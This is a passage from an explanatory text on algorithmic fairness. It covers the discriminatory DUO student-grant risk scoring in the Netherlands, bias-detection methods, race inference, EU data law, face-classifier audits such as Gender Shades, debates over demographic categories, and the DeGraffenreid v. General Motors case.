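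For example, two 19-year-olds who each live 3 km from their parents both have an R₂ of 75 and an R₃ of zero. The student in lower vocational education scores 1.2 × 75 = 90, and the university student scores 0.8 × 75 = 60. DUO called a score of 80 or more "very high" risk and a score of 60 to 79 "high". If it did not know the distance, it gave a score of zero and called the risk unknown.

According to a letter to parliament, Ministerie van OCW's *Studiefinanciering* (2024), DUO staff went through the list and chose students to visit after looking at their living situation, so a high score did not automatically lead to a visit. An outside firm then visited the address or questioned neighbours. DUO judged the firm's report and could reclaim the grant and impose a fine.

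### Counting students by origin

In June 2023 journalists reported that the checks fell mostly on students with a migration background, and the education minister stopped the scoring. The evidence was indirect. The student had a migration background in 98% of the court cases over reclaimed grants, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*. The consultancy PwC compared postcodes and concluded only that DUO had probably checked people in neighbourhoods with many migrants more often than the risk score would justify.

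Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, has data on where residents and their parents were born. DUO sent it the students' records, and the office returned counts by origin for 1,401 groups, such as university students aged 19 and 20. It rounded the counts to the nearest ten and withheld figures for very small groups, so DUO did not learn any individual's origin. The foundation Algorithm Audit analysed the counts and published the results in *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024).

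In 2014, 248,650 students received the grant. About 22% had a non-European migration background, meaning that the student or at least one parent was born outside Europe. The table compares them with students of Dutch origin.

| Outcome in 2014 | How many times as likely for students with a non-European background |
|---|---|
| High or very high risk score | 2.0 |
| Selected for a home visit | 6.2 |
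| Visited, but no misuse found | 3.0 |

The last row shows false positive shares, the statistic Amsterdam chose. About 1.3% of all students with a non-European background had an unfounded visit, compared with about 0.4% of all students of Dutch origin.

Education and distance were proxies for a non-European background. In lower vocational education, 63% of students had such a background, compared with 13% at university. Age had the opposite effect, since students with a non-European background were older on average and older students scored lower, but this did not cancel out the effect of education and distance.

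The staff's selection widened the gap. Even among students with a high risk score, those with a non-European background were 5.5 times as likely to be selected as those of Dutch origin. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced. It mentioned work instructions as a possible cause, because staff skipped student houses and looked for students registered with relatives, but did not investigate this further.

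As in Amsterdam, the false discovery rate gives the opposite result. The published counts imply that DUO found misuse in about 60% of its visits to students with a non-European background and 16% of its visits to everyone else. Algorithm Audit attributes the many violations in the first group largely to excessive checking. That explains why DUO found more cases in this group, but not why it found misuse in a larger share of its visits. These students may have misused the grant more often, or DUO may have judged similar evidence against them more harshly. Talks with neighbours were sometimes enough for a student to lose the grant, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024), and DUO lost one in four court cases. DUO had also checked random samples of students, but they were too small to help settle the question.

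Missing data made the 2019 risk scores look more favourable to students with a non-European background. They were 0.9 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to get a high score. But DUO did not know the distance for 11,260 of about 50,000 students, and 71% of those 11,260 had a non-European background. The distance was often missing because DUO had no address for the parents. Among students with a known risk, 48% of those with a non-European background had a high score, against 34% of everyone else. Staff selected students with a non-European background 3.6 times as often as students of Dutch origin.

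### Apology and compensation

An unequal effect is indirect discrimination only if the rule has no adequate justification. Researchers could check the justification with DUO's random samples from 2014 and 2017. Age and education did not predict misuse well enough to justify using them. Distance had some predictive value, but only at certain distances and only for students in higher education.

The government apologised for indirect discrimination in March 2024. That October a court in Overijssel ruled that DUO could not use evidence from a home visit because it had selected the student through a discriminatory process. Two weeks later the minister announced that DUO would reverse all fines and repayment demands from the risk-based checks, for about 10,000 students. The ministry put the cost at €47 million, plus administrative costs.

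In April 2026 the government also accepted liability for damages. Ministerie van OCW's *Studiefinanciering* (2026) sets out an offer of €500 each to about 12,000 people whom inspectors visited without further consequences, and €2,000 each plus interest to about 10,000 who had to repay money or pay a fine. People in the second group can ask for an individual assessment instead. The ministry expects the scheme to cost €80 million, about half of it for administration, and to run until 2030.

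The offer does not depend on a student's origin. It also covers people who misused the grant, because the evidence against them is inadmissible too. The government can therefore compensate for discrimination without deciding who belongs to the disadvantaged group.

The Dutch data protection authority also found a violation without needing data on origin. PrivacyWeb's *DUO discrimineerde met risicoscore fraudeaanpak* reports that it objected to DUO treating students differently by education, distance and age without an objective justification. Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* (2024) argues that the profiling discriminated by socio-economic status as well as by race. In June 2026 a state commission on discrimination advised the government to stop data-driven profiling in public services altogether, according to Advalvas' *Stop met DUO-achtige opsporing van fraude* (2026).

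### Searching for groups without a list

Holstege and colleagues, several of whom work at Algorithm Audit, tested whether a computer could have detected the problem without the counts from Statistics Netherlands. Their unsupervised bias detection tool looks for groups of similar people with unusual outcomes. The user supplies the data and a bias metric, a number for each person. For DUO, the metric was 1 for a high or very high risk score and 0 otherwise. The procedure has these steps:

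1. Set aside 20% of the students for testing, and treat the rest as one cluster.
2. Take the cluster in which the metric varies most. For a yes-or-no metric, that is the cluster with a rate closest to 50%.
3. Split it into two clusters of people with similar features, and keep the split if both are large enough.
4. Repeat with clusters that the tool has not yet tried to split, until none are left.
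5. Assign each student in the test set to the most similar cluster, and check whether the cluster's rate differs from that of all other students by more than chance would explain.
6. Have people examine the clusters and judge whether the difference may be discrimination.

The tool groups people by their features, so it does not directly search for the largest possible gap. The metric determines which cluster to split next. The researchers also used the metric to choose the minimum cluster size, preferring a size that gave large differences between clusters and small differences within them.

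The students were held out because an algorithm that searches enough groups will find some with a high rate by chance. In simulations without real bias, Holstege and colleagues found that using held-out data, together with a stricter threshold when there were several clusters, prevented these false alarms.

On the 2014 data the tool returned three clusters.

| | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | Cluster 3 |
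|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 56,354 | 123,203 | 35,042 |
| Typical members | University students far from their parents | Students in higher professional education | Vocational students near their parents |
| High risk score | 3% | 19% | 50% |
| Estimated non-European background | 10% | 17% | 41% |

The differences persisted in the test data. The researchers calculated the last row afterwards from the Statistics Netherlands counts, which the tool had not used.

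### Why a cluster is not a protected group

Cluster 3 has by far the largest share of students with a non-European background, but most of its members do not have one. By the estimates in the table, cluster 3 contains only about a third of all students with a non-European background, while about half are in cluster 2, where the rate of high scores was slightly below average. An agency that used cluster 3 as a proxy for migration background would also overestimate the gap in high scores. In the test data, 49% of cluster 3 had a high score, against 14% of other students. Algorithm Audit's counts for students with a known risk give 37% for those with a non-European background and 16% for everyone else.

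The DUO data were also an easy test, because the tool received education, age and distance, the three features that largely determine the score. Anyone with the points table could have worked out that vocational students living near their parents would score high. The tool would be more useful for a complicated model whose rules nobody can read. But DUO could not have learned from the points table or the clusters that these students often had parents from outside Europe, so someone had to suspect it and find data to check it.

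The analysis left out the 34,050 students with an unknown risk, of whom nearly 40% had a non-European background. It also examined only the score, although the disparity grew most when staff chose whom to visit. The researchers could have used selection for a visit as the metric instead.

The clusters also depend on the settings. In an earlier run by Algorithm Audit, the cluster with the most high scores contained only students in higher vocational education. Students in lower vocational education, the level with the largest share of students with a non-European background, were in other clusters.

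Holstege and colleagues accept that their tool cannot establish unlawful discrimination and call it a starting point for human assessment. EU non-discrimination law protects people on grounds such as ethnic origin, but not on the ground that they are vocational students living near their parents. A lawyer would still have to link the cluster to a protected ground, and DUO could then try to justify its rule.

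### Asking people or inferring their race

The obvious alternative is to ask people. They can then describe themselves, but some will decline, and those who answer may differ from those who don't. Students may be especially reluctant to tell an agency their origin if it can take away their grant. (Missing answers are also a problem in New York City's audits of hiring tools.)

In the United States, where lenders generally may not ask about race except for mortgages, regulators and researchers have often inferred it. Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which Marc Elliott and colleagues published in 2009, combines a person's surname s with their neighbourhood g. The probability that the person belongs to racial group r is:

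P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) ÷ Σ [P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)]

The sum in the denominator runs over all racial groups r′. P(r | s) is the share of people with surname s who belong to group r, and P(g | r) is the share of group r that lives in neighbourhood g. The formula assumes that surname and neighbourhood are independent within each racial group.

Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white, and that 3 in 100,000 Black Americans and 1 in 100,000 white Americans live in a certain neighbourhood. The probability that a resident with that surname is Black is (0.4 × 3) ÷ (0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1) = 67%. An analyst may then simply label this person Black.

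As with the mislabelled taxpayers in the audit example, BISG's errors can make a measured gap too small or too large. Suppose a lender approves 60% of its 1,000 Black applicants and 80% of its 1,000 white applicants, so the real gap is 20 percentage points. BISG mislabels 300 of the Black applicants as white and 100 of the white applicants as Black.

| | Approved among those labelled Black | Approved among those labelled white | Measured gap |
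|---|---|---|---|
| Errors unrelated to approval | 500 of 800 (62.5%) | 900 of 1,200 (75%) | 12.5 points |
| The 300 mislabelled Black applicants have an approval rate of 80% | 440 of 800 (55%) | 960 of 1,200 (80%) | 25 points |

The second case could arise if Black applicants in mostly white neighbourhoods have higher incomes. BISG would mislabel these applicants most often, so the measured gap would be too large. Using probabilities instead of firm labels does not remove this problem, because the errors would still be related to approval.

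PwC's postcode comparison in the DUO case relied on a similar inference. After the results based on Statistics Netherlands counts came in, the Dutch education ministry (OCW) wrote that the distortion seemed even stronger than PwC's work had suggested, though it warned that the methods were not directly comparable.

### Protecting the worst-off unknown group

One method that improves results for the worst-served people sets a minimum group size α, as a share of all people, and solves:

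minimise over models: the largest average loss in any group of at least size α

The loss measures how wrong the model is about a person. If α is 20%, the worst possible group is the 20% of people with the highest losses, so the developer does not have to list any groups. Holstege and colleagues warn that such methods do not always produce equal rates across the usual demographic groups.

This method would have been hard to apply at DUO, because calculating a loss requires knowing whether a student misused the grant. DUO had reviewed only 3,179 of the nearly 250,000 students in 2014 and had not chosen them at random. The method also doesn't measure a gap between known groups, so the minister could not have used it to find out whether the checks disadvantaged students with a migration background.

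### What EU law allows

Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits the use of data that reveal ethnic origin, religion, health, sexual orientation and some other characteristics, unless an exception applies. One exception is explicit consent, but consent must be freely given, which is doubtful when someone depends on the organisation for money. Another applies when a law permits the use for reasons of substantial public interest. Age and sex are not on the list, so a developer can check for sex bias far more easily than for ethnic bias. The prohibition also covers inferred ethnicity, since the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that it applies to data that reveal a sensitive characteristic indirectly.

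Article 10(5) of the AI Act of 2024 allowed providers of high-risk AI systems to use such data where this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It did not cover AI systems outside the high-risk category, or organisations that only use a system someone else supplies.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, replaced Article 10(5) with a new Article 4a, which extends the permission to providers and users of other AI systems and models. In January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities asked legislators to clearly limit the scope of the new permission and to keep the condition of strict necessity, according to the National Law Review. IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* reports that the amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026.

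Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists the main conditions for providers of high-risk systems. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must be insufficient for the purpose. The provider must secure the data, restrict their reuse and delete them once it has corrected the bias.

Article 4a, in force as of late 2026, permits the use of sensitive data but does not require anyone to collect them. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring and public benefits, which include examining training data for bias, were due to apply from August 2026. The Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Even the wider permission might not have covered DUO's score, because the Act's definition of AI is not meant to include systems that only carry out rules written by people.

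### Privacy against measurement

Past misuse of sensitive data supports critics of collecting it. During the Second World War, the German occupiers used Dutch population registers, which recorded religion, to find Jewish residents. In the more recent childcare benefits scandal, the Dutch tax authority had applicants' nationality on record and used it as an indicator of risk. Data collected to detect discrimination can leak, and a later government or manager can use them to discriminate. Minorities bear most of this risk, with no guarantee that anyone will act on what the checks find.

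The counterargument is that leaving the group out of the data did not protect the students at DUO. The agency scored more than 350,000 of them. Establishing the size of the disparity required outside data, and an organisation that cannot measure a disparity can also deny that it exists.

This reply is strong, but a lack of sensitive data was only part of DUO's failure. The ministry admits that it and DUO did too little about earlier warnings and never properly evaluated the selection process. DUO could have found from its own random samples that its criteria were weak, without knowing anyone's origin.

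Going through Statistics Netherlands avoids part of the dilemma, because the agency that makes the decisions never holds the sensitive data. Dutch public bodies have since tested a similar approach on an algorithm of the unemployment agency UWV. The approach works for origin because Statistics Netherlands already has data on where people and their parents were born, but it could not use those data to identify someone's religion or sexual orientation. The counts classed migrants' grandchildren as students of Dutch origin, so nobody knows whether DUO checked them more often as well. Counts are also not enough for de-biasing methods such as reweighting or separate thresholds, which require knowing each person's group.

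## Face analysis and the choice of race and gender categories

DUO's data had no column for migration background, whereas face datasets often have columns for race and gender, which someone has usually filled in by looking at the photographs. Researchers who test face-analysis software therefore have to decide which groups to use and how to tell who belongs to them.

### The Gender Shades audit

In 2017 several companies sold software that labelled a face as male or female. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested the products of Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. About 80% of the people in one existing test set and 86% in another had lighter skin, so Buolamwini and Gebru built their own set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries partly because their parliaments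 include many women.

"Gender Shades" recorded skin type instead of race, for two reasons. People who identify as Black in the United States have many different skin tones, so a test set of lighter-skinned Black people would reveal little about how the software performs on darker-skinned ones. Racial categories also differ between countries and change over time. The study used the Fitzpatrick scale, a set of six skin types that dermatologists use to assess the risk of skin cancer, and a dermatologist made the final assignments. It then grouped types I to III as "lighter" and types IV to VI as "darker", because a skin type judged from a photograph can easily be off by one.

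"Gender Shades" labelled each politician as male or female, the same two labels used by the products it tested. It based these labels on the politician's name, title and appearance, and acknowledged that this reductionist view of gender leaves out transgender identities.

| Share misclassified | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
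| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

(Buolamwini and Gebru define these error rates as one minus the positive predictive value, which would make them shares of the people given a label. But for Microsoft and IBM the four figures, weighted by group size, average out to the overall error, so they must be shares of each group.)

Microsoft's error rate was 10.7% for all women and 12.9% for all darker-skinned people. The rate for darker-skinned women was 20.8%, which neither figure shows. Women's error rate was 1.7 percentage points higher than men's among lighter-skinned people and 14.8 points higher among darker-skinned people.

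About 97% of the darker-skinned politicians sat in African parliaments, whose photographs tended to be of lower quality, so image quality could have caused the gap in error rates. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore analysed the South African portraits separately, because they were of good quality and covered a wide range of skin types. Darker-skinned women still had error rates of 24% to 36%, while none of the products misclassified any lighter-skinned women. However, there were only about 27 lighter-skinned women, and a product with a true error rate of 10% would classify all 27 correctly about one time in 17. The result for darker-skinned women is much more reliable because there were about 150 of them.

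Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that skin colour itself may not have caused the software's errors, because it may go together with face shapes, or with ways of presenting as a man or woman, that were rare in the training data. *How Computers See Gender* (Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker, 2019) cites later research in which neither skin type nor hair length predicted whether a classifier would be right, while the eyes, cheeks and lips mattered most. Skin type is easier to label consistently than race, but it too may be a proxy for other characteristics.

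A second test in August 2018 used the same portraits, after all three companies had released new versions. The difference in error rate between the best and worst groups fell from 20.8 to 1.5 percentage points at Microsoft, from about 34 to 3.6 at Face++, and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. Overall errors also fell, so the gaps narrowed without a loss of accuracy. The systems from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31% and 23% of darker-skinned women.

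IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on a similar set of faces, compared with 17% in the second test. IBM had counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident.

### Tests in 2025 and 2026

Some gender classifiers still have the same weakness. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) tested three of them on faces produced by two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. InsightFace correctly classified 39.5% of the Black women from the older version and 58.5% of those from the newer one, while DeepFace correctly classified 32.5% and 58.5%. The only gender a generated face has is the one specified in the prompt, so some of these errors could come from the generator. But the third classifier, FairFace, correctly classified at least 95.5% of the women of each race in the test, which suggests that most of the images were recognisable as women.

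Face recognition is a different task, in which software decides whether two photographs show the same person. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests recognition software continuously. In 2019 it found that most algorithms performed differently across demographic groups. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that the disparities remained in September 2026.

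NIST's *FRTE Demographics* describes how the agency measures differences in false match rates between demographic groups. NIST sets each face recognition algorithm's threshold so that it wrongly matches 3 in 100,000 pairs of different people overall. It then calculates the rate separately for five regions of birth, five age groups and two sexes, and divides the highest rate by the lowest. Missed matches are often due to poor photographs, such as those of dark-skinned people taken in bad light, and better cameras can reduce them. False matches occur even with excellent photographs and can arise when the training data contain too few people from a group.

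British police search a national database of custody photographs about 25,000 times a month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands "Urgent Clarity" on Facial Recognition Bias Claims*. The National Physical Laboratory tested the facial recognition software in 2025. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the false positive rate at one of the lower threshold settings was 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people, with a particularly high number of errors for Black women. The Home Office said it had bought a replacement with no statistically significant bias.

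The police had a reason to keep the threshold low. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces had complained that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. The ICO, the data protection regulator, learned of the bias only in late November 2025. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls it disappointing that nobody had told the regulator earlier.

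### People a male/female classifier cannot get right

All of these tests use two sexes. Scheuerman and colleagues instead collected 2,450 Instagram portraits, 350 for each of seven hashtags that people had used to describe their own gender. They ran the portraits through four commercial gender classifiers and compared each result with the portrait's hashtag.

| Hashtag | Average correct | Lowest | Highest |
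|---|---|---|---|
| #woman | 98.3% | 95.1% | 100% |
| #man | 97.6% | 95.4% | 99.4% |
| #transwoman | 87.3% | 77.4% | 94.3% |
| #transman | 70.5% | 61.7% | 76.0% |
| #agender, #genderqueer, #nonbinary | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last row follows from how the services work, since each could return only two gender labels. One genderqueer user had written in capitals that people should not call them "girl" or "she", but every service classified their portrait as female.

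A developer could apply equalized odds to such a classifier and require the same accuracy for men and women. Suppose that 1% of men and 1% of women are trans, and that the classifier has the average accuracies in the table. This treats #man and #woman as cisgender, which Scheuerman and colleagues warn is not certain. Accuracy for all men is then 0.99 × 97.6 + 0.01 × 70.5 = 97.3%, and for all women it is 98.2%. The developer can close this gap by raising accuracy for cisgender men to 98.5% while accuracy for trans men stays at 70.5%.

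The developer could also collect data on who is trans and add a constraint for trans men and trans women. That might reduce errors for these groups, but it would not help non-binary people. Both possible outputs are wrong for them, so their error rate is 100% whatever the threshold or weights. A third output would not solve the problem either, because a face does not show whether someone is non-binary.

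The assumption behind the two outputs is common in research as well as in products. Os Keyes reviewed 58 papers on the subject and found that researchers treated gender as binary more than 90% of the time and as unchangeable more than 70% of the time, according to Privacy International's *Facial recognition research erases trans and nonbinary people*.

Clarifai, one of the tested companies, responded by making a weaker claim: it called its output "gender appearance" and used the labels "masculine" and "feminine". *Fairness through Feedback* (2025) proposes that people should be able to correct how a system classifies them. This respects how they see themselves, but a service that can ask users for their gender has little need to guess it. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would withdraw gender classification from its face service.

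### When the categories change

Even the race categories in official standards change. The US census used the category "Mulatto" from 1850 to 1920. In 1997 the federal government split "Asian or Pacific Islander" into two categories. In March 2024 its Office of Management and Budget revised the standards again, merging the questions on race and Hispanic ethnicity and adding a category for people of Middle Eastern or North African descent, whom agencies had previously counted as white.

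Agencies had until March 2029 to comply, but in 2025 the Office extended the deadline by six months. That December, its chief statistician said the Trump administration had begun a new review of the standards. American datasets may therefore follow either version for years.

This can decide whether a model passes a test. Suppose an employer tolerates a difference of up to 5 percentage points between the highest and lowest selection rates, and its screening model selects applicants as follows.

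| | Applicants | Selected | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White (2024 standard) | 900 | 450 | 50% |
| Middle Eastern or North African | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Black | 200 | 90 | 45% |
| White (1997 standard) | 1,000 | 480 | 48% |

The model fails with the 2024 categories because the gap is 20 points. The 1997 categories combine the first two rows into one group with a rate of 48%, which reduces the gap to Black applicants to 3 points, so the model passes with the same decisions about the same 1,200 people.

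Merging groups can never widen the range of rates in a test like this, because a merged group's rate always lies between the rates of its parts. An organisation that wants to pass therefore has a reason to prefer broad groups.

If the test also requires that a gap be statistically significant, splitting a group can help the organisation instead. Suppose a model selects 500 of 1,000 white applicants and 38 of 100 Asian applicants. Chance would produce a gap this large only about one time in 45, so the model fails at the usual limit of one in 20. If the Asian applicants are split into two groups of 50, with 19 selected in each, the rate is still 38%. But chance would produce a gap this large between either group and white applicants about one time in ten, so neither gap is significant and the model passes.

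### One person, several labels

Two organisations can use the same list of categories and still classify the same person differently. Buolamwini and Gebru had annotators judge people's skin type and gender, while Scheuerman and colleagues used people's own descriptions of themselves. NIST uses region of birth in place of race, so a woman of Indian descent born in Nairobi counts as East African, but a Black man born in London does not. Statistics Netherlands would classify both people by where they and their parents were born.

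Alex Hanna, Emily Denton and colleagues point out in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) that "race" in a dataset may mean how people identify, what they look like or how a third party sees them, and that these are different and sometimes competing variables.

No single way of assigning race or gender categories is always right. If a security guard stops people who look Black to him, the relevant category is the one he sees, regardless of what they would write on a form. If a lender uses inherited wealth, family history is more relevant than appearance. Misgendering means contradicting what a person says about their own gender, so detecting it requires knowing how that person describes themselves.

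The choice of categories matters most when a dataset takes its labels from another source. In *Identities are not Interchangeable*, Wang (2025) notes that age changes predictably over time, gender changes unpredictably, and race usually does not change, though how people report it can depend on context. Developers can therefore update an old record of someone's age easily, but a record of gender may be wrong if it is old. Wang concludes that developers may have to collect some labels again for each time and setting.

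### People who share a label

Even when the categories are stable and everyone agrees on who belongs in each, a system can treat people in the same group very differently. The "darker" group in Gender Shades covers three of the six Fitzpatrick skin types, and Buolamwini and Gebru call the scale coarse for most of the world's skin tones, because three of its types can apply to people perceived as white.

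Newer research often uses the Monk scale, which has ten tones. *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026) applied it to several widely used face datasets and found that none had a significant share of the five darkest tones. This includes FairFace and FACET, which their makers designed for fairness tests. A classifier could thus have equal error rates for "lighter" and "darker" faces on such a dataset when it has hardly met anyone with very dark skin. (A trained model assigned the tones in this study, so some of them may be wrong.)

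Disability is an even broader category. A deaf applicant and an applicant who uses a wheelchair may have little in common except that others treat them as different. If a video interview tool fails only deaf applicants, an average over both groups can hide that failure. Wang recommends interviewing people to find such differences when a group is too small or too varied for statistics.

The label can also leave people out entirely. By Wang's figures, sorting Americans into Black and white in 2023 would omit 11% of the population, and sorting them into men and women would omit 1% to 2%. One remedy is to count a person in two groups. This can be informative for multiracial people, but counting a non-binary person as both a man and a woman misclassifies them again.

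### Race and sex as social positions

Better labels would reduce all of these problems, but a more radical criticism is that race and sex are the wrong kind of thing to be variables in a model. Hanna and colleagues argue that fairness research treats race as an attribute of an individual, when it is a relation between people that institutions produce and maintain. On this view, a person is Black in the United States partly because of how police, employers, banks and neighbours treat people with certain ancestors or a certain appearance. Decker, Wegner and Leicht-Scholten (2024), in *Challenging “Subgroup Fairness”*, add that turning such a category into a number makes it look like a natural, objective fact.

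This is a particular problem for counterfactual fairness, which depends on changing only a person's race or sex. Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann (2020) argue this in *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?*

1. To calculate a counterfactual, one changes race or sex in the causal model and leaves the mechanisms behind the other variables, such as neighbourhood, education or income, as they were. Causal modellers call this assumption modularity.
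2. The assumption makes sense only if race or sex is something separate from those variables, in the way that a switch is separate from a lamp.
3. If being a woman or being Black consists partly in those social facts, they are not effects of a separate trait. One cannot change the category and leave in place the arrangements that make it what it is.

An invented lender shows why this matters in practice. Suppose income, in thousands of dollars, follows the equation:

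income = 30 + 4A + 6N + U

A is 0 for Black applicants and 1 for white ones, N is 0 for a poor neighbourhood and 1 for a rich one, and U stands for everything else about the person. The lender approves anyone with an income of at least 40. A Black applicant from a poor neighbourhood earns 35, so U is 5, and the lender rejects her.

Whether the lender would have approved her if she had been white depends on how the analyst treats neighbourhood. If the analyst sees neighbourhood as a consequence of race and assumes that she would then have lived in the rich neighbourhood, her income becomes 30 + 4 + 6 + 5 = 45, the lender approves her, and its original decision violates counterfactual fairness. If the analyst treats neighbourhood as a separate fact about her and changes only her race (A), her income becomes 39, the lender still rejects her, and the original decision is counterfactually fair.

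Both analysts can use the same data, which show that race and neighbourhood are correlated but not which changes belong to "being white". Kusner and colleagues would reply that this is an ordinary disagreement about causes, and that counterfactual fairness at least forces the analysts to state it openly. That is a real advantage over methods that leave such assumptions hidden. But for Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, more data about causes would not resolve the disagreement, because it is about what race is and which parts of it a lender may take into account. The analysts have to answer those questions before they can apply the formula.

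The objection doesn't apply to narrower counterfactuals. A researcher can send an employer two CVs that are identical except for the name and see whether the replies differ. This changes what the employer believes about the applicant's race, a definite event that the researcher controls, so nobody has to imagine the applicant living another life. The experiment can detect direct discrimination but not the disadvantages that shaped the CV. It also doesn't isolate race perfectly because, as Wang observes, one cannot choose a typically "Black" first name without also choosing a gender.

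### Different attributes, different problems

Technical papers often introduce the sensitive attribute with a phrase such as "A is the protected attribute, for example race or gender", and then treat all such attributes alike. Wang's main argument is that the choice of attribute should often make a difference. Racism, sexism, ageism and discrimination against disabled people work in different ways, so anyone who takes a method used for one attribute and applies it to another should explain why it is still suitable.

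Wang gives the example of a well-known benchmark for stereotypes in language models. Its makers took stereotypes about particular groups, such as that women should not work in science and technology, and applied each one to every group. The benchmark therefore also includes a sentence saying that Asians should not work in these fields, which is nearly the opposite of the usual stereotype. A model's response to that sentence is a poor measure of prejudice against Asians.

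Another benchmark compares people over 60 with younger people, although the main US law against age discrimination in employment protects workers from the age of 40. A model that disadvantages 50-year-olds could therefore score well on this benchmark. Mitigation methods also do not transfer reliably. Wang cites a comparison of 19 methods for handling differences between training and test data, which found inconsistent results across datasets and attributes.

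Wang does not want a separate method for every group. Researchers can calculate pay gaps, for example, in the same way for women, ethnic minorities and disabled people, and a common method may draw attention to groups they have neglected. She also thinks that considering the context can shorten the list of groups to check. For a chatbot that teaches algebra, she would examine gender, race, age and learning ability, but probably not marital status.

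This advice is sensible, but it relies on experts knowing in advance which groups are at risk. Amsterdam looked at nationality, for good historical reasons, and overlooked parents. A developer who follows Wang would still need a way to look for groups that nobody expected to be at risk.

Decker and colleagues propose replacing isolated attributes with personas, detailed descriptions of imaginary people. Developers would write them together with the people a system affects. A persona can combine a job, a family situation and several identities, and may help a developer notice a problem early. But a persona does not provide an error rate, so it cannot replace measurement. Decker and colleagues had not yet tested the idea, and they warn that personas can also reproduce stereotypes.

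### Why coarse categories remain useful

The best evidence that coarse categories are useful comes from audits that use them. Gender Shades used two skin groups and two genders, all open to the criticisms above, and still found error rates of up to 34.7% in one group and less than 1% in another. Three companies then improved their products. The British police test also used broad racial groups, and the rates it found for Black and white people differed by a factor of more than 100. No plausible change to the group boundaries would remove a difference that large.

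Researchers can have good reason to measure race even though it is a social construction. Money is also a social construction, and poverty is still real. If employers or police officers treat people according to crude categories, researchers need those categories to detect it. Hanna and colleagues accept this and want researchers to keep measuring race while thinking about how they do it.

Discrimination law also depends on named grounds. To decide whether a hiring test disadvantages women, a court has to compare them with another group, and a regulator tracking a disparity over ten years needs definitions that stay the same. Fixed categories also make it harder for an organisation to choose whichever grouping makes its model pass.

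This reply is much more convincing when a system fails the test than when it passes. A large gap between two broad groups is strong evidence of a problem even if the groups are badly drawn. But a small gap is weak evidence that there is no problem, because the people the system misclassifies most often may be a minority within one of the groups, like the trans men in the tests of gender classifiers, or may be missing from the table.

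## How courts have treated discrimination on combined grounds

The face classifiers in Gender Shades misclassified darker-skinned women far more often than one would expect from the figures for all women or all darker-skinned people. Four decades earlier, an American court had faced a similar problem when five Black women sued General Motors (GM). The court refused to consider Black women as a group.

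### The layoffs at General Motors

In January 1974, during a recession, GM cut the workforce at its St. Louis plant from 8,561 to 6,378. GM's agreement with the union required it to dismiss the most recently hired workers first, and the cuts reached back to those hired after 24 May 1968.

The plant had hired almost all of its Black women after that date. According to the Eighth Circuit's appeal judgment in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977), the plant employed only one Black woman before 1970, a janitor. It hired 6 in 1970, 11 in 1971, none in 1972 and 137 in 1973. By late 1973 it had 155 Black women among about 8,500 workers. All of them except the janitor lost their jobs in the layoffs, while the plant as a whole lost about a quarter of its workers.

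Until May 1970, GM kept women off most of the assembly line. It cited Missouri laws that barred women from working more than nine hours a day or around moving machinery. Some women worked in the "cushion room", which made seats and upholstery, but none was Black.

Emma DeGraffenreid and four others sued on behalf of Black women under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US law against employment discrimination. They argued that the seniority rule prolonged the effects of the earlier exclusion. They said that if GM had not discriminated, they would have applied between 1965 and 1967 and had enough seniority to keep their jobs.

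### Race and sex tested separately

The district court ruled in 1976 that the women could claim race discrimination or sex discrimination, but not a combination of the two. It reasoned that Congress had not meant to create a "super-remedy" for people who could invoke two grounds.

The court then rejected the sex claim. It reasoned that GM had hired women before Title VII took effect, so the seniority system could not be prolonging an earlier exclusion of women. The women GM had hired were white, but their race made no difference to a claim about sex alone. The court also accepted GM's reliance on the Missouri laws.

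The district court dismissed the race claim without ruling on its merits, although summaries of the case often suggest otherwise. The court considered the claim viable but wanted to merge it with another race discrimination suit against GM. The plaintiffs objected that this would defeat the purpose of their case, since a suit on behalf of all Black workers would also cover Black men, whom GM had treated differently. The court dismissed the claim after the judge in the other suit refused the merger.

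On appeal, the Eighth Circuit wrote that it did not "subscribe entirely" to this reasoning, but did not say which part it rejected. It upheld the dismissal of the challenge to the seniority system for a different reason. Weeks earlier, in *Teamsters v. United States* and *United Air Lines v. Evans*, the Supreme Court had ruled that a genuine seniority system is lawful even if it prolongs the effects of past discrimination. The plaintiffs would therefore probably have lost this part of the case even if the courts had recognised Black women as a group. The same rule was an obstacle for white women and Black men. *Alternatives to Seniority-Based Layoffs* describes seniority-based layoffs as the major obstacle to job security for women and minorities.

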